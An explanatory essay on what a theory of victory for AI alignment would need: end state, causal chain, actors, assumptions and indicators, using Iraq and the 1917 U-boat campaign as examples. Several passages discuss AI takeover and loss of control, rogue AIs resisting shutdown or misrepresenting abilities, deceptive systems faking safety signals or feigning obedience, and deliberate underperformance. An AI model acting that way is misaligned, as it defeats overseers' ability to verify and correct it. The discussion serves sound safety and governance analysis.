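# What a credible theory of victory for AI alignment would have to specify

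## What a theory of victory is, and why AI safety borrowed the idea

A theory of victory is an explicit account of what a plan is meant to achieve and why its actions should achieve it. Military strategists developed the idea for war. Since 2024, people who work on AI governance (the laws, agreements and institutions that steer how people build and use AI) have applied it to the question of how humanity could get through the arrival of AI systems more capable than itself without a catastrophe. Proposals for doing so tend to list actions, such as funding research or negotiating treaties. Anyone who proposes such actions should also explain why they would produce that result.

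### The missing reason in military plans

Later writers on strategy keep returning to a definition in *Obama's COIN Toss* (Cohen, 2009), a Washington Post column responding to the speech in which President Obama set out a new approach to the war in Afghanistan. Cohen defined strategy as "the art of choice that binds means with objectives" and gave it three components. The first is priorities, which determine where resources go, even if that leaves other efforts short. The second is sequencing, which determines what comes first. The third is a theory of victory, which Cohen glossed as "we will succeed for the following reasons". Obama had named an objective, thwarting al-Qaeda, and some means, chiefly a surge of 30,000 troops for 18 months. Cohen called the rest of the strategy "the hard part" and asked where it was.

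The British-American strategist Colin Gray made the same point about plans in general, calling the military planner "ipso facto, a theorist" (quoted in Hoffman 2020, *The Missing Element in Crafting National Strategy*). In Gray's view, a plan is a theory of how to reach a goal, and the commander has nothing more certain to act on until events unfold. Steve Heffington, who teaches at the US National War College, writes in an essay for the Modern War Institute that everyone who writes a strategy has such a theory, but most people do not know what theirs is.

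Heffington's favourite case is George Kennan, the American diplomat whom historians credit with the Cold War policy of containing the Soviet Union. In Heffington's reading, Kennan produced a reason to expect success, not the strategy that the United States followed: if the West kept control of certain key regions and nobody attacked or undermined it, it would outlast the Soviet system. That reason stayed at the core of American strategy between 1948 and 1991, even though the strategy changed repeatedly. A theory of victory is therefore separate from the list of actions, and can stay the same even when that list changes several times.

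Much of the recent writing on the subject began as criticism of a formula. In 1989 Colonel Arthur Lykke defined strategy as ends (objectives) plus ways (courses of action) plus means (the instruments for pursuing them), and the US Army War College taught the definition widely. Jeffrey Meiser, a political scientist, attacked it in 2016. In *Bringing a Method to the Strategy Madness*, Meiser (2024) says the formula tends to reduce strategy to allocating resources, so planners ask whether they have enough troops for the job but not what effect the troops will have. M. L. Cavanaugh, also writing for the Modern War Institute, objects that the formula leaves out the enemy.

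Hoffman shares the complaint but wants to keep the formula and repair it. Hoffman observes that writers on strategy from B. H. Liddell Hart to John Lewis Gaddis weigh ends against means but leave out causation, as Hoffman's own earlier list of strategic fundamentals did. Hoffman would make planners answer the question "How and why does this work?" openly enough for others to criticize the answer. A reply to Cavanaugh in War Room, an Army War College publication, similarly argues that the formula has real flaws but that Cavanaugh expects too much of it.

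Several of these writers prefer the phrase "theory of success". Hoffman argues that national strategies rarely aim to defeat anybody. According to Heffington, the Defense Department will look for a theory of victory, the State Department for a theory of success and the aid agency USAID for a theory of change. Meiser argued for "theory of success" but reports hearing that the phrase has since become a meaningless buzzword in defence planning. The field of AI governance adopted "theory of victory", which goes back at least to a 1979 article by Gray on nuclear strategy. Stigler (2025), in *Reason for Victory*, cites that article alongside a definition published in 2024 by the research organisation RAND, "a causal story about how to defeat an adversary".

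### If, then, because

The most usable version of the idea comes from Peter Viggo Jakobsen of the Royal Danish Defence Academy. *Causal Theories of Threat and Success* (Jakobsen, 2022) reduces it to one sentence: if we do X, then Y will happen, because of Z. A full theory has four parts. The assumptions are what the planner takes for granted, usually because nobody can check them in time. The hypothesis is that X causes Y. The reason, Z, is the argument for why it does. The evidence shows that this argument has held up before, in this case or in similar ones.

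Jakobsen's main example is NATO's response to Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. NATO's members agreed that they wanted to prevent a conventional attack on the Baltic states, but they could not know what the Russian leadership wanted. Offensive realists think states expand whenever they would lose little by doing so, while defensive realists think states mostly try to keep what they have. Jakobsen completes the same sentence under each assumption and concludes that NATO would need a different military force in each case.

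| | Assumption: Russia wants to expand | Assumption: Russia wants to keep what it has |
|---|---|---|
| If NATO… | shows that it can deny Russia a quick, cheap gain | signals that it will fight, and stops expanding eastward |
| then Russia will not attack, because… | an attack pays only when quick success looks likely | Russia uses force only to avoid losing its buffer or its influence |
| Force this calls for | seven brigades, about 35,000 troops | a tripwire force of about 5,000 |
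| How it could go wrong | Moscow fears a surprise attack and strikes first | Russia overruns the small force and keeps what it has taken |

The figure of seven brigades comes from a RAND study, which estimated that Russia could overrun the Baltics in less than 60 hours. A tripwire force could not stop such an attack. It is meant to deter one by ensuring that the attacker would be at war with the whole alliance. In 2016 NATO chose the tripwire, with four multinational battlegroups in the Baltic states and Poland.

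Setting the argument out like this lets critics see which assumptions to challenge, which a troop count alone would hide. The sevenfold difference in force size follows from a belief about intentions that neither side could prove. The tripwire argument also requires NATO to stop expanding, which no deployment of soldiers can achieve.

Jakobsen judges both theories logically sound, and the evidence did not settle the matter because the same wars fit both. Russia's use of force in Georgia, Ukraine and Syria is consistent with a state that strikes when it expects a fast win, and also with one defending its influence with limited aims. Jakobsen therefore advises planners to work with more than one theory and hedge between them, which is roughly what NATO did. It backed the 5,000 troops with a quick-reaction force of 20,000, and put 30 battalions, 30 air squadrons and 30 warships on thirty days'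 notice. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the alliance had 40,000 troops to deploy in its eastern member states.

Meiser would have planners also write down a theory of failure before they act, explaining how the action might achieve less than they hope or something else altogether. Meiser's example is the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. The Biden administration's theory was that a rapid exit would keep American casualties low and have no immediate effect on Afghanistan's stability. If officials had also written down how a rapid exit could make the Afghan forces collapse, they might have noticed that this was at least as likely as the outcome they expected, and planned for it.

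Jakobsen offers seven questions for testing a causal claim, but warns that causation in human affairs is probabilistic and that planners should not try to predict beyond the first-order effects of an action. That is a problem for AI, where almost any plan for reaching a safe future depends on a long chain of effects. Evidence is also scarcer for AI. Stigler, who counts even a casual assumption as a theory, points out that leaders sometimes have no comparable history to consult. When President Kennedy faced the Cuban Missile Crisis, he had recently read a memorandum by the economist Thomas Schelling on manipulating risk to gain bargaining advantage, and Schelling's reasoning on that subject relied on hypothetical situations. Plans for superhuman AI similarly have little history to draw on and rest mostly on logic, which is a reason to state that logic more carefully.

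### What the AI plans are meant to prevent

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. The last condition is the hard one to meet because developers shape a modern AI system by training it and cannot simply inspect the result to find its goals. Good behaviour during tests is evidence about those goals, but not proof.

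Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that nothing stops AI progress at the human level. It gives the example of the board game Go, in which AI went in about a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

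A misalignment catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of human control, caused by AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend. Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like the present ones. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, who has called a 10% chance within twenty years reasonable and on another occasion put the existential threat above 50%. These figures are personal judgements, and the gap between Hinton's two estimates shows how weakly the evidence constrains them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), also from MIRI, lists misalignment as one danger alongside misuse by malicious actors, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in, meaning a tyranny that nobody can later remove.

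Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. It matters to planners mostly because it could shorten the time they have. If each generation of systems speeds up work on the next, a plan that takes five years may have far less time than that to run.

### From war to AI governance

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies scenarios for advanced AI, brought these two literatures together in 2024. One post in its series, *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, proposed theories of victory as one way to test a strategy ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). A later post made the full case for using them. BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, a reading list from a course on AI, credits that later post to Katzke and Bullock and summarizes it as a call for people in AI governance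 to state their theory of victory.

Katzke and Bullock objected that the field defined its goal as a list of disasters to avoid, such as loss of control and catastrophic misuse, with separate measures for each. They thought it easier to steer towards one good outcome than away from several bad ones, and they compared the situation to chess. Beginners who try to memorise every opening trap do worse than those who learn one sound arrangement of pieces and build it whatever the opponent does. The comparison makes the proposal look a little better than it is, because chess players trust such an arrangement after many games, and humanity cannot practise with superintelligence first. Their second, stronger argument is that measures against one danger can make another worse, and that organisations without a stated goal may be working against each other without knowing it.

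The post divides a theory of victory into an end state, which it calls an endgame, and a strategy for getting there. The end state has to provide existential security, a condition in which the risk of existential catastrophe is negligible and stays that way. Katzke and Bullock want the expected time before failure to be hundreds or thousands of years. The end state also has to keep humanity's options open, so a world that is permanently safe but permanently mediocre doesn't qualify.

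A strategy must be plausible, which rules out hoping to persuade every AI company to voluntarily stop at once. It must also prescribe action, so it cannot rely on luck, such as an unforeseen technical barrier halting AI progress forever.

The last criterion is robustness. A theory of victory should hold up across plausible scenarios for how soon transformative AI arrives, how quickly it improves after that and how hard alignment proves to be. Few single plans could do this, and the post instead accepts a set of conditional plans, each specifying an end state and a route to it for a given scenario. Another survey, *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, shows what such a set might look like. It favours international cooperation in developing AI when timelines are long and alignment is fairly easy. It finds more merit in one side's pursuit of a strategic advantage when timelines are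 shorter or alignment is moderately hard, especially if cooperation looks unlikely. A global moratorium may become necessary when alignment is very hard or timelines are extremely short, but the survey rates this the least viable of the three strategies.

The Convergence criteria are stricter than Jakobsen's scheme about the end state but looser about how to reach it. They require a strategy to be plausible, whereas Jakobsen requires a stated reason and evidence for it. Katzke and Bullock sketched three candidate theories of victory (a moratorium, a single AI-backed enforcer and a lead for defensive technology) without choosing among them.

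The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, later published a broader survey. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, sets out nine "strategic visions", or high-level views of how to get through the transition to a world with powerful AI. According to BlueDot, the visions lie along two axes, from private to government control and from centralised to distributed development. The report rates each vision for feasibility and for its effect on three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war, and the concentration of power in a small group. It acknowledges that these ratings are subjective, and the ratings, shown as colours in a table, do not explain why a vision would work.

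The map is more useful for finding what people disagree about. Delaney and colleagues trace the choice of vision back to "cruxes", empirical uncertainties such as the pace of AI progress and how far AI will upset the balance between states, and forward to policies. Better cybersecurity at AI developers looks good under almost every vision, but a larger American lead over China looks less valuable to someone whose vision depends on preserving an international balance of power. As with the seven brigades, whether a larger lead helps depends on an assumption its supporters may never have stated.

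Some people doubt that anyone should commit to a path yet. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the capacity to act later. (This is Charlie Bullock, not the Bullock of the Convergence post.) The advice suits a period when nobody knows which scenario is coming. But it assumes that the new capacity will be ready, and governments willing to use it, before events close off the options. A planner who postpones choosing a route therefore still has a causal theory to defend.

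Calls for explicit plans have become more pressing as AI has advanced. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out a detailed scenario, which it calls a positive vision, in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. In December, Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) complained that the leading AI companies still have nothing comparable. The essay argues that most of their leaders know that letting AI systems take charge is deeply unwanted, but have no better solution. Mowshowitz thinks the only alternative that is at least no worse is not to build superintelligence at all. The companies would dispute this criticism, but they would need a written theory of victory to answer it.

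### Five requirements for a plan

The military analogy is imperfect because war involves a thinking opponent, and AI risk may or may not. A review of Gray's *Modern Strategy* on The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the maxim that a plan succeeds against "not blind nature, but an adversary". Milevski, in *Western strategy's two logics*, treats the contest with an adversary as one logic of strategy and the use of means to reach an end as the other. Much of alignment resembles engineering, where the material is difficult but does not try to defeat the engineer. A capable misaligned system might try to defeat the people working to align it, and it could then fake the signs they use to judge whether their plan is working.

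No established standard exists for judging an AI plan as a theory of victory. The following list combines ideas from the military writers and the Convergence criteria, and others could divide the same material differently.

1. An end state: the lasting condition of the world that the plan aims to reach. The description has to be precise enough for people to tell whether they have arrived.
2. A causal chain: the sequence of steps by which the plan's actions are supposed to lead to the end state, with Jakobsen's "because" filled in at each step.
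3. Actors: who takes each step, and what would make them take it. A general can usually count on an army to follow orders. Nobody commands the AI companies and governments on which these plans depend, so their motives have to be part of the theory.
4. Assumptions, with fallbacks: what the plan takes for granted, and what its backers will do if that turns out to be false. Meiser's theory of failure belongs here, as does the Convergence demand for robustness.
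5. Indicators: things people can observe that show whether a step in the chain is holding. Hoffman asks for constant evaluation while a strategy is under way, and Heffington has students ask beforehand what information would change their minds.

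## The end state: what would count as having succeeded

The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows how planners can specify an end state and still treat an earlier milestone as the finish. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2008), the immediate stated goal was to remove Saddam Hussein's regime and destroy its ability to use weapons of mass destruction or pass them to terrorists. The regime fell after about three weeks of major combat, but American troops then spent years fighting an insurgency as the country slid into civil war.

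### Iraq, on paper and in practice

General Tommy Franks, who led the planning as head of US Central Command, divided the Iraq war into four phases. RAND's *After Saddam*, a history prepared for the US Army, quotes the goals Franks briefed to President Bush in December 2001. Phase III, the main fighting, would end with "regime forces defeated or capitulated" and "regime leaders dead, apprehended, or marginalized". Phase IV covered everything afterwards. Its end state was a representative government in a country that could defend its borders and keep internal order, without weapons of mass destruction. Franks expected this to take years, and the briefing chart gave the duration as "unknown".

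The planners had therefore addressed what should follow Saddam. Notes to *Final Preparations for War and its Aftermath*, a chapter of the memoir by the Pentagon official Douglas Feith, record that military planning documents also listed political goals, including the rule of law and democratic institutions. But nobody had settled how Iraq would get such a government or who would run the country in the meantime. RAND found that Washington never told the planners whether the postwar authority would be military or civilian. Franks left governance, constitutions and relations between Iraq's sects out of his briefings to the president because these subjects were not ordinarily the military's business, according to a history from NDU Press, the publisher of the National Defense University. The same history reports that Stephen Hadley, then deputy national security adviser, later explained the delay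 by saying that visible preparations for a postwar Iraq would have persuaded everyone that the diplomacy was a pretence.

The troop numbers show which goal people acted on. The initial invasion force had about 140,000 troops, though Franks had warned that Phase IV might need as many as 250,000. RAND applied the ratio from Bosnia and Kosovo, 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, to Iraq's 25 million people and got at least 500,000. Administration officials still intended to cut the force to between 30,000 and 40,000 by the autumn of 2003. When American forces entered Baghdad, Franks halted the deployment of another division, although Iraq had not reached the end state in his own plan. In mid-April he told commanders to prepare to start leaving in as little as sixty days.

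By then looters were stripping infrastructure that the invading forces had deliberately spared, and the Iraqi police and army, which planners had counted on to keep order, had largely dispersed. Central Command finished its detailed reconstruction plan at the end of April, after the worst of the damage was done. In *The U.S. Army in the Iraq War*, the Army's official history, Rayburn, Sobchak and colleagues describe how insurgents, militias and the Iranian regime filled the power vacuum that summer. Uprisings spread across the country in April 2004, and by 2006 even the coalition's leaders recognized that Iraqis were fighting one another for power.

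The U.S. Army's *On Point II*, which covers the period after Baghdad fell, calls the removal of the regime an overwhelming success and says that the government and the military were unprepared for what followed. Hoffman thinks the United States had a narrow theory of military victory in Iraq but no wider theory of success with which to answer General David Petraeus's question, "Tell me how this ends." RAND cautions that nobody can prove better planning would have produced a stable country. A safer, narrower conclusion is that writing down an end state achieves little if people feel free to stop when they reach something else.

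### Winning at one level and losing at another

The vocabulary for this kind of failure comes from *Theory of Victory* (Bartholomees 2008), by a military historian at the US Army War College. A tactical victory is a battle won, which people can judge by casualties, prisoners and ground taken. An operational victory is a successful campaign. A strategic victory is a favourable political situation after the war, and only this level counts in the end. In a story Bartholomees retells, an American colonel told a North Vietnamese officer that the United States had won all the battles, and the officer replied that this might be so but was irrelevant.

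Bartholomees also separates achievement from decisiveness. Achievement is how much of its strategy a side carried out, on the battlefield and in the immediate politics. Decisiveness is how far the result settled the issue that caused the war, and it can be negative if the war makes that issue worse. In 1918 the First World War looked like a victory for Britain, France and the United States. Most people now regard it as a military success that left the underlying disputes unresolved and aggravated some. Bartholomees would therefore not count a result that lasted only weeks or months as a strategic victory.

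These levels have rough counterparts in AI. A model that behaves well throughout its safety tests is a tactical success. A company that builds a superintelligence that does what the company intended has won a campaign. Whether humanity is then safe depends on what every other developer builds and on what that superintelligence's successors are like.

Unlike victory in war, success in AI alignment can't be decided by public opinion. For Bartholomees, victory in war is an assessment rather than a fact, and the public ultimately makes that assessment. President Sadat could present the 1973 war to Egyptians as a victory even though Israeli forces had cut off one of the two attacking Egyptian armies, and their belief that they had won helped make peace possible. With AI, everyone could sincerely believe that the danger had passed and be no safer, because a deceptive system could still be waiting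 for a better opportunity.

### No takeover

The simplest definition of success is that AI systems never seize control. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this more precise by saying that an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown or misrepresenting its abilities. A loss of control is the extreme case, in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. Carlsmith prefers this term to "takeover", which suggests a coordinated plot. Many AIs with different goals could go rogue separately, fight among themselves and still end up with all the power, much as humans came to dominate other species without any group of humans planning it.

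Any plan must avoid this outcome, but avoiding it makes a poor end state. The world meets that condition today and would keep meeting it right up until a failure, so meeting it doesn't show that the work is done.

It may also be too narrow. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power or even being hostile. These systems have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, the people in charge have less reason to give others what they want. Each step can look sensible, because a firm that automates outcompetes one that doesn't, and a government that earns its revenue from AI depends less on its citizens. No single breakthrough is necessary, and Kulveit and colleagues think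 the result could be an existential catastrophe.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes a group of gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose their influence. Advanced AI depends on chip factories, power grids and investors, so if the institutions supporting them decayed badly enough, progress could stall and people would have a chance to recover. This objection is weaker against a version in which institutions keep working very efficiently but no longer for people.

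Carlsmith replies differently, by treating the danger as a separate problem. If people voluntarily give AIs enough power to run civilization, and the AIs never seek more than their makers intended, Carlsmith does not count it as a loss of control, though it could still be bad. Carlsmith thinks writers on alignment have too often confused how to stop AIs from grabbing power with how to make sure things go well when AIs hold it. The distinction helps researchers divide up the work. It also shows a gap that a theory of victory would have to fill, because a plan that only stopped AIs from grabbing power could succeed completely and still leave people unable to influence their future.

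### Solving, handling or avoiding the problem

Carlsmith's own definition of success adds a positive goal, access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases and faster science. Safety without those benefits is "costly non-failure", and safety with them is "victory". Carlsmith then distinguishes three ways not to fail:

- People **avoid** the problem if they never build superintelligent agents. That is the position now.
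- They **handle** it if they build such agents and keep control, but cannot safely get the agents' main beneficial abilities out of them. They might, for example, trust the agents only with mathematics.
- They **solve** it if they build such agents, keep control and can safely elicit those abilities, meaning that they get the performance an AI would deliver if it were trying its best to do the task as they wanted.

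Avoiding or handling the alignment problem can still count as victory in Carlsmith's sense if the benefits arrive by another route, such as narrower AI or enhanced human minds. Someone who wants to halt AI development and someone who wants to align superintelligence can therefore both be aiming at victory.

The definition is deliberately modest. It does not require AIs that fully share human values, methods that will work for every more powerful successor, or even safety in the near term. Carlsmith accepts that one developer could solve the problem too late, when a rogue AI was already loose or more reckless rivals held most of the power. Access to benefits requires only that some humans could use a superintelligence well, so a totalitarian regime that had one and used it for oppression would satisfy the condition.

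This makes solving the alignment problem an operational victory in Bartholomees's terms. Carlsmith says that solving it is not enough on its own, and values it mainly because it would allow safe superintelligent help with whatever comes next, including governing AI and designing its next generation. Solving alignment is a reasonable goal for a research programme, but a government that adopted it as an end state could repeat Franks's mistake of starting to withdraw once the campaign was won.

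### The arithmetic of lasting risk

Existential security, which the Convergence criteria require, is the strictest of the four candida standards. The risk has to stay negligible because even a small risk accumulates over time.

If the risk of catastrophe each year is a constant *p*, the chance of avoiding one for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over a long enough period, any constant risk above zero makes catastrophe almost certain.

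If the risk instead starts at 1% a year and declines smoothly, halving every ten years, it adds up to a finite total even over infinite time. That total is the starting rate multiplied by the halving time and divided by the natural logarithm of 2, which is 0.01 × 10 / 0.693, or about 0.144. The chance that catastrophe ever happens is then 1 − *e*^(−0.144), or about 13%. A slower decline would raise that chance, because the total is proportional to the halving time.

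| Annual risk | Chance of catastrophe within a century | Chance over all time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 63% | approaches 100% |
| Starts at 1%, halves every 50 years | 42% | 51% |
| Starts at 1%, halves every 10 years | 13% | 13% |
| Constant one in a million | 0.01% | approaches 100% |

The bottom row illustrates the main objection to requiring the risk to keep falling. At one in a million a year, the average wait for a catastrophe is a million years. If a constant rate is low enough, other limits on humanity's future will matter more, and people would do better to work on those. On this view, the hard part is reaching a low rate, and whether it keeps falling afterwards hardly matters. The ten-year example gives the objection some support, since half of the all-time risk falls in the first decade.

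The objection is arithmetically correct, but in practice nobody knows how to hold a risk constant for a thousand years, let alone a million. When the Cold War ended, a reasonable person might have called the remaining nuclear danger tolerable provided it kept falling, and it arguably has not. A downward trend also gives some protection if the starting level was misjudged. Anyone who proposes a constant low risk as an end state should explain what will keep it constant when governments change and technology gets cheaper.

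Carlsmith objects to seeking permanent safety from loss of control, because it seems like an attempt to "grip too hard" and because some ways of stabilizing the world, such as large amounts of control from above, are frightening in themselves. Carlsmith would rather put future people in a position to get safe superintelligent help and let them deal with their own problems. That relieves present planners of an impossible burden, but it works only if future people inherit a situation stable enough to use the help.

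### A temporary safe position

A plan can aim for a goal short of the end state, as long as its authors say what that goal is for. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses "waystation" for an intermediate milestone that can serve as a main goal of current planning. In the essay, a developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built so far, and its safety range is the most powerful AI it could build safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Developers can do this by extending the range through safety research, by getting better at measuring where it ends, or by holding back from building more powerful AI.

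A global pause is a waystation of the last kind. Others in the essay include AI systems that can do alignment research, methods for proving that a system is safe, and a powerful coalition of countries that take the danger seriously. Some plans use several in sequence. As Carlsmith understands it, MIRI's leadership favours a global pause, followed by enhancing human intelligence so that smarter people can work on alignment. Carlsmith doubts that enhanced people would automatically be safe, since much of people's trust in one another depends on no individual being able to take over the world.

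Carlsmith's test is that a good waystation makes it clear why the path becomes much easier from there. The fall of Baghdad in April 2003 fails this test. It removed an army and a dictator, but also the police, and how to reach a representative government became no clearer. A pause in AI development could fail similarly if nobody used the time. It would prevent a catastrophe while it lasted, but when it ended, developers would face the same problem, perhaps with cheaper and more plentiful chips.

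Accumulating risk also limits how long anyone can safely stay at a waystation. At 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is a little under 10% over ten years, which some people would accept if the alternative were worse, but it reaches 63% over a century, as before. A plan that relies on a waystation with that annual risk needs a route onward and some idea of when to take it.

### Open options and the final say

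A secure world can also be terrible. A dictatorship with perfect surveillance might keep the risk from misaligned AI close to zero indefinitely, but later generations could not remove the dictatorship. To guard against such lock-in, the Convergence criteria also require an end state to keep humanity's options open.

A successful end state cannot keep every option open. It has to at least rule out building a superintelligence nobody can control, and any institution strong enough to enforce that ban might be strong enough to close other options. A description of the end state therefore has to specify what is fixed, what people can still change, and who could dismiss the enforcers if they abused their power.

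The sharpest disagreement is over whether humans must always keep the final authority. *What Success Might Look Like*, an essay from the Substack Working Through AI, argues that they should. It compares three kinds of goal that people could give to powerful AI. A static goal is a single, permanent specification of human values. A semi-static goal is a fixed procedure by which the AI works out for itself what to pursue. Under a fully dynamic goal, humans stay permanently in the loop and can redirect the AI even when it is strongly convinced that they are wrong. The essay favors this last kind because human values are vague and keep changing. It also argues that if somebody eventually finds an excellent static solution, people who have kept control could still adopt it, whereas fixing the AI's goals too early may be irreversible.

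The essay describes how strange such control would be. One character, Charlie, questions superintelligent AIs about their plans and gives them feedback. Charlie could not catch an AI that set out to deceive, so other AIs would have to. Human authority therefore depends on most of the AIs being honest and wanting human approval. People have the final say much as a constitutional monarch might, and the arrangement lasts only as long as the AIs believe in it.

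Carlsmith leaves the question more open, allowing that perhaps humanity should eventually hand its role to AIs entirely, and that it may need to do so sooner than it would like. But Carlsmith does not think anyone yet knows how to do this well, and imagines a goal state in which humans are still trying to understand and shape their situation with the help of superintelligent assistants. Carlsmith also denies that human control is good by definition, since a dictator's AI might have better values than the dictator, and keeping AIs permanently obedient could be a serious wrong if their interests matter morally.

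Both sides can agree that a mistaken handover may be impossible to reverse, which is a strong reason for delay. The case for handing over sooner depends on how much harm delay would do, for example if rivals who let AI make every decision outcompete those who insist on understanding each one. The AI 2040 plan includes a handover of authority in its scenario, so the question is a practical one. Any plan that includes a handover should specify what would justify trusting the AIs and whether anyone could take the authority back.

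### Could two observers agree?

A useful test of an end state is whether a well-informed supporter of the plan and a well-informed opponent could agree that the world had reached it. The goals for Phase III in Iraq pass easily, because anyone could see whether the regime had fallen. The goal for Phase IV was harder to judge, because people can argue for a long time about whether a government is representative. In April 2003 the goal that was easier to check prevailed, so passing the test doesn't make a goal the right one.

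If AIs were openly coercing or killing people, the observers would have little reason to disagree about whether a takeover had occurred. Gradual disempowerment is harder to judge, because both observers might see elected governments still in office but disagree about whether voters influenced anything.

Carlsmith's definition of solving the problem would also be hard to apply. It requires knowing what an AI could do if it tried its best, and an AI that deliberately held back might look just like one that had reached its limit.

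Existential security is the hardest end state to verify, because it depends on a probability too small to observe. If the annual risk of catastrophe were constant at nearly 3%, a century would still pass without one about 5% of the time. Ruling out an annual risk of one in a thousand with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and even that record would be biased, because only survivors could compile it. A track record can't establish existential security on any useful timescale, so a plan that aims at it has to translate it into conditions people can inspect, such as who has enough computing power to train a dangerous system and who is able to stop them.

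Waystations are much easier to check than an end state. Two observers could agree that no developer was training models above a stated size if inspectors had access to the large data centres. They would still have to argue about whether this pause was making the next step easier.

Human authority falls in between. The observers could order a powerful AI to abandon a project that it strongly favoured, and watch whether it did. Refusal would show that humans lacked authority over it, but if it complied, the opponent could still say that it had obeyed only because disobedience was not yet safe, and the demonstration could not rule that out.

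## The causal chain from action to outcome

In December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff (1916), chief of the German Admiralty Staff, argued for unrestricted submarine warfare in a memorandum to Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, the head of the army command. Submarines would sink merchant ships around Britain without warning, including the ships of neutral countries. The memorandum set a goal that anyone could check, a British request for peace before 1 August 1917, and detailed how the campaign would achieve it. Planners rarely state a causal chain so precisely. The first link in this chain held, but the plan still contributed to Germany's defeat.

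### Five months to defeat Britain

Germany was short of time and food. The potato crop had failed, and the country was entering what Germans later called the Turnip Winter, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Submarines and Submarine Warfare*. Holtzendorff thought a war lasting beyond August 1917 would exhaust everybody and ruin Germany. In his view, only British energy kept France and Italy fighting, and Britain depended on ships.

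He estimated that Britain's imports travelled in 10.75 million tons of shipping. He expected submarines to sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million in five months, and fear to keep away two-fifths of the neutral ships, another 1.2 million tons. Together that made 4.2 million tons, or 39% of the total. After a poor harvest in North America, Britain would also have to fetch grain from as far away as Australia, and the longer voyages would tie up another 720,000 tons.

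Holtzendorff's calculation ended at a loss of 39%. He asserted that Britain could not bear this loss because it lacked the authorities and the public discipline to ration food. He expected a break with the United States and accepted it, because he thought American troops and money could not make a difference before Britain gave in.

| Link | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines sink enough ships | 600,000 tons a month | about 652,000 tons a month from February to June 1917 |
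| Neutral ships stay away | two-fifths of them stop sailing to Britain | Germany soon agreed to let its neutral neighbours go on trading with Britain |
| Britain cannot manage with fewer imports | no effective rationing, no substitute for wheat | Britain changed what it grew, ate and shipped |
| Britain asks for peace | before 1 August 1917 | Britain fought on |
| The United States arrives too late | negligible effect | it declared war on 6 April 1917 and had half a million soldiers at the front by the summer of 1918 |

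The monthly figures in the table's first row come from *Atlantic U-boat Campaign* (Abbatiello, 2016). Sinkings fell short of the target in February and March, reached 860,334 tons in April and stayed above 600,000 in May and June. In late April the British began to group inbound merchant ships into convoys with armed escorts. Holtzendorff's staff had dismissed convoys as easy prey, but sailing in convoy made ships harder to find and dangerous to attack. Holger Herwig reports in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* that only 393 of the 95,000 ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoy were lost.

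Herwig's account of the British economy explains more of the failure. Holtzendorff had counted tons of shipping without asking what the ships carried. Britain needed 15,000 tons of grain a day, which four ships could deliver, so the government gave grain priority over other cargo. County officials made farmers plough about a million acres of grassland in 1917. Bakers mixed other flours into "war bread", which saved about thirteen weeks' supply of wheat flour over two years. Britain also postponed building houses to leave enough timber for the coal mines. Compulsory rationing came too late to explain how Britain survived the first five months. 1914-1918-Online's *Food and Nutrition (Great Britain and Ireland)* (2025) dates the first local schemes to December 1917 and the national decision to January 1918.

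Karl Helfferich, the German vice-chancellor, had seen the gap beforehand. His memoir, reprinted in *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (Gay 2026), quotes the telegram he sent to the chancellor on 9 January 1917, the day the leadership made its decision. He argued that nobody could prove what percentage of lost trade would make Britain give up. He also warned that if America entered the war, it might eat a tenth less grain and send Britain the 1.7 million tons saved, about three months' supply, so the campaign might even leave Britain with more bread. Helfferich lost the argument. Herwig observes that even the fiercest opponents of the campaign debated it on the basis of Holtzendorff's statistics.

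A German parliamentary committee that investigated the decision in 1920 thought the plan had also removed financial pressure on Britain. Britain needed dollars to pay for American food and munitions, and the US Federal Reserve Board had warned American banks against buying more British securities. The committee concluded that Britain and its allies had to either draw America into the war or think seriously about a negotiated peace. Its members were writing after a defeat, and may have been too hopeful about the peace that Germany missed. But if they were even partly right, the submarine campaign relieved Britain of a pressure that was already having an effect.

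The plan was not absurd. In April 1917 Admiral John Jellicoe, the professional head of the Royal Navy, told an American colleague that the Germans would win unless Britain stopped the losses. Without convoys he might eventually have been right. But Jellicoe, like Holtzendorff, was watching the tonnage sunk, which didn't measure how much the British could change what they grew and ate. Herwig also blames the size of the German force, which had on average only 32 submarines on patrol in the waters around Britain. More submarines would have helped, but the force was large enough to meet its target, so the target must have been wrong.

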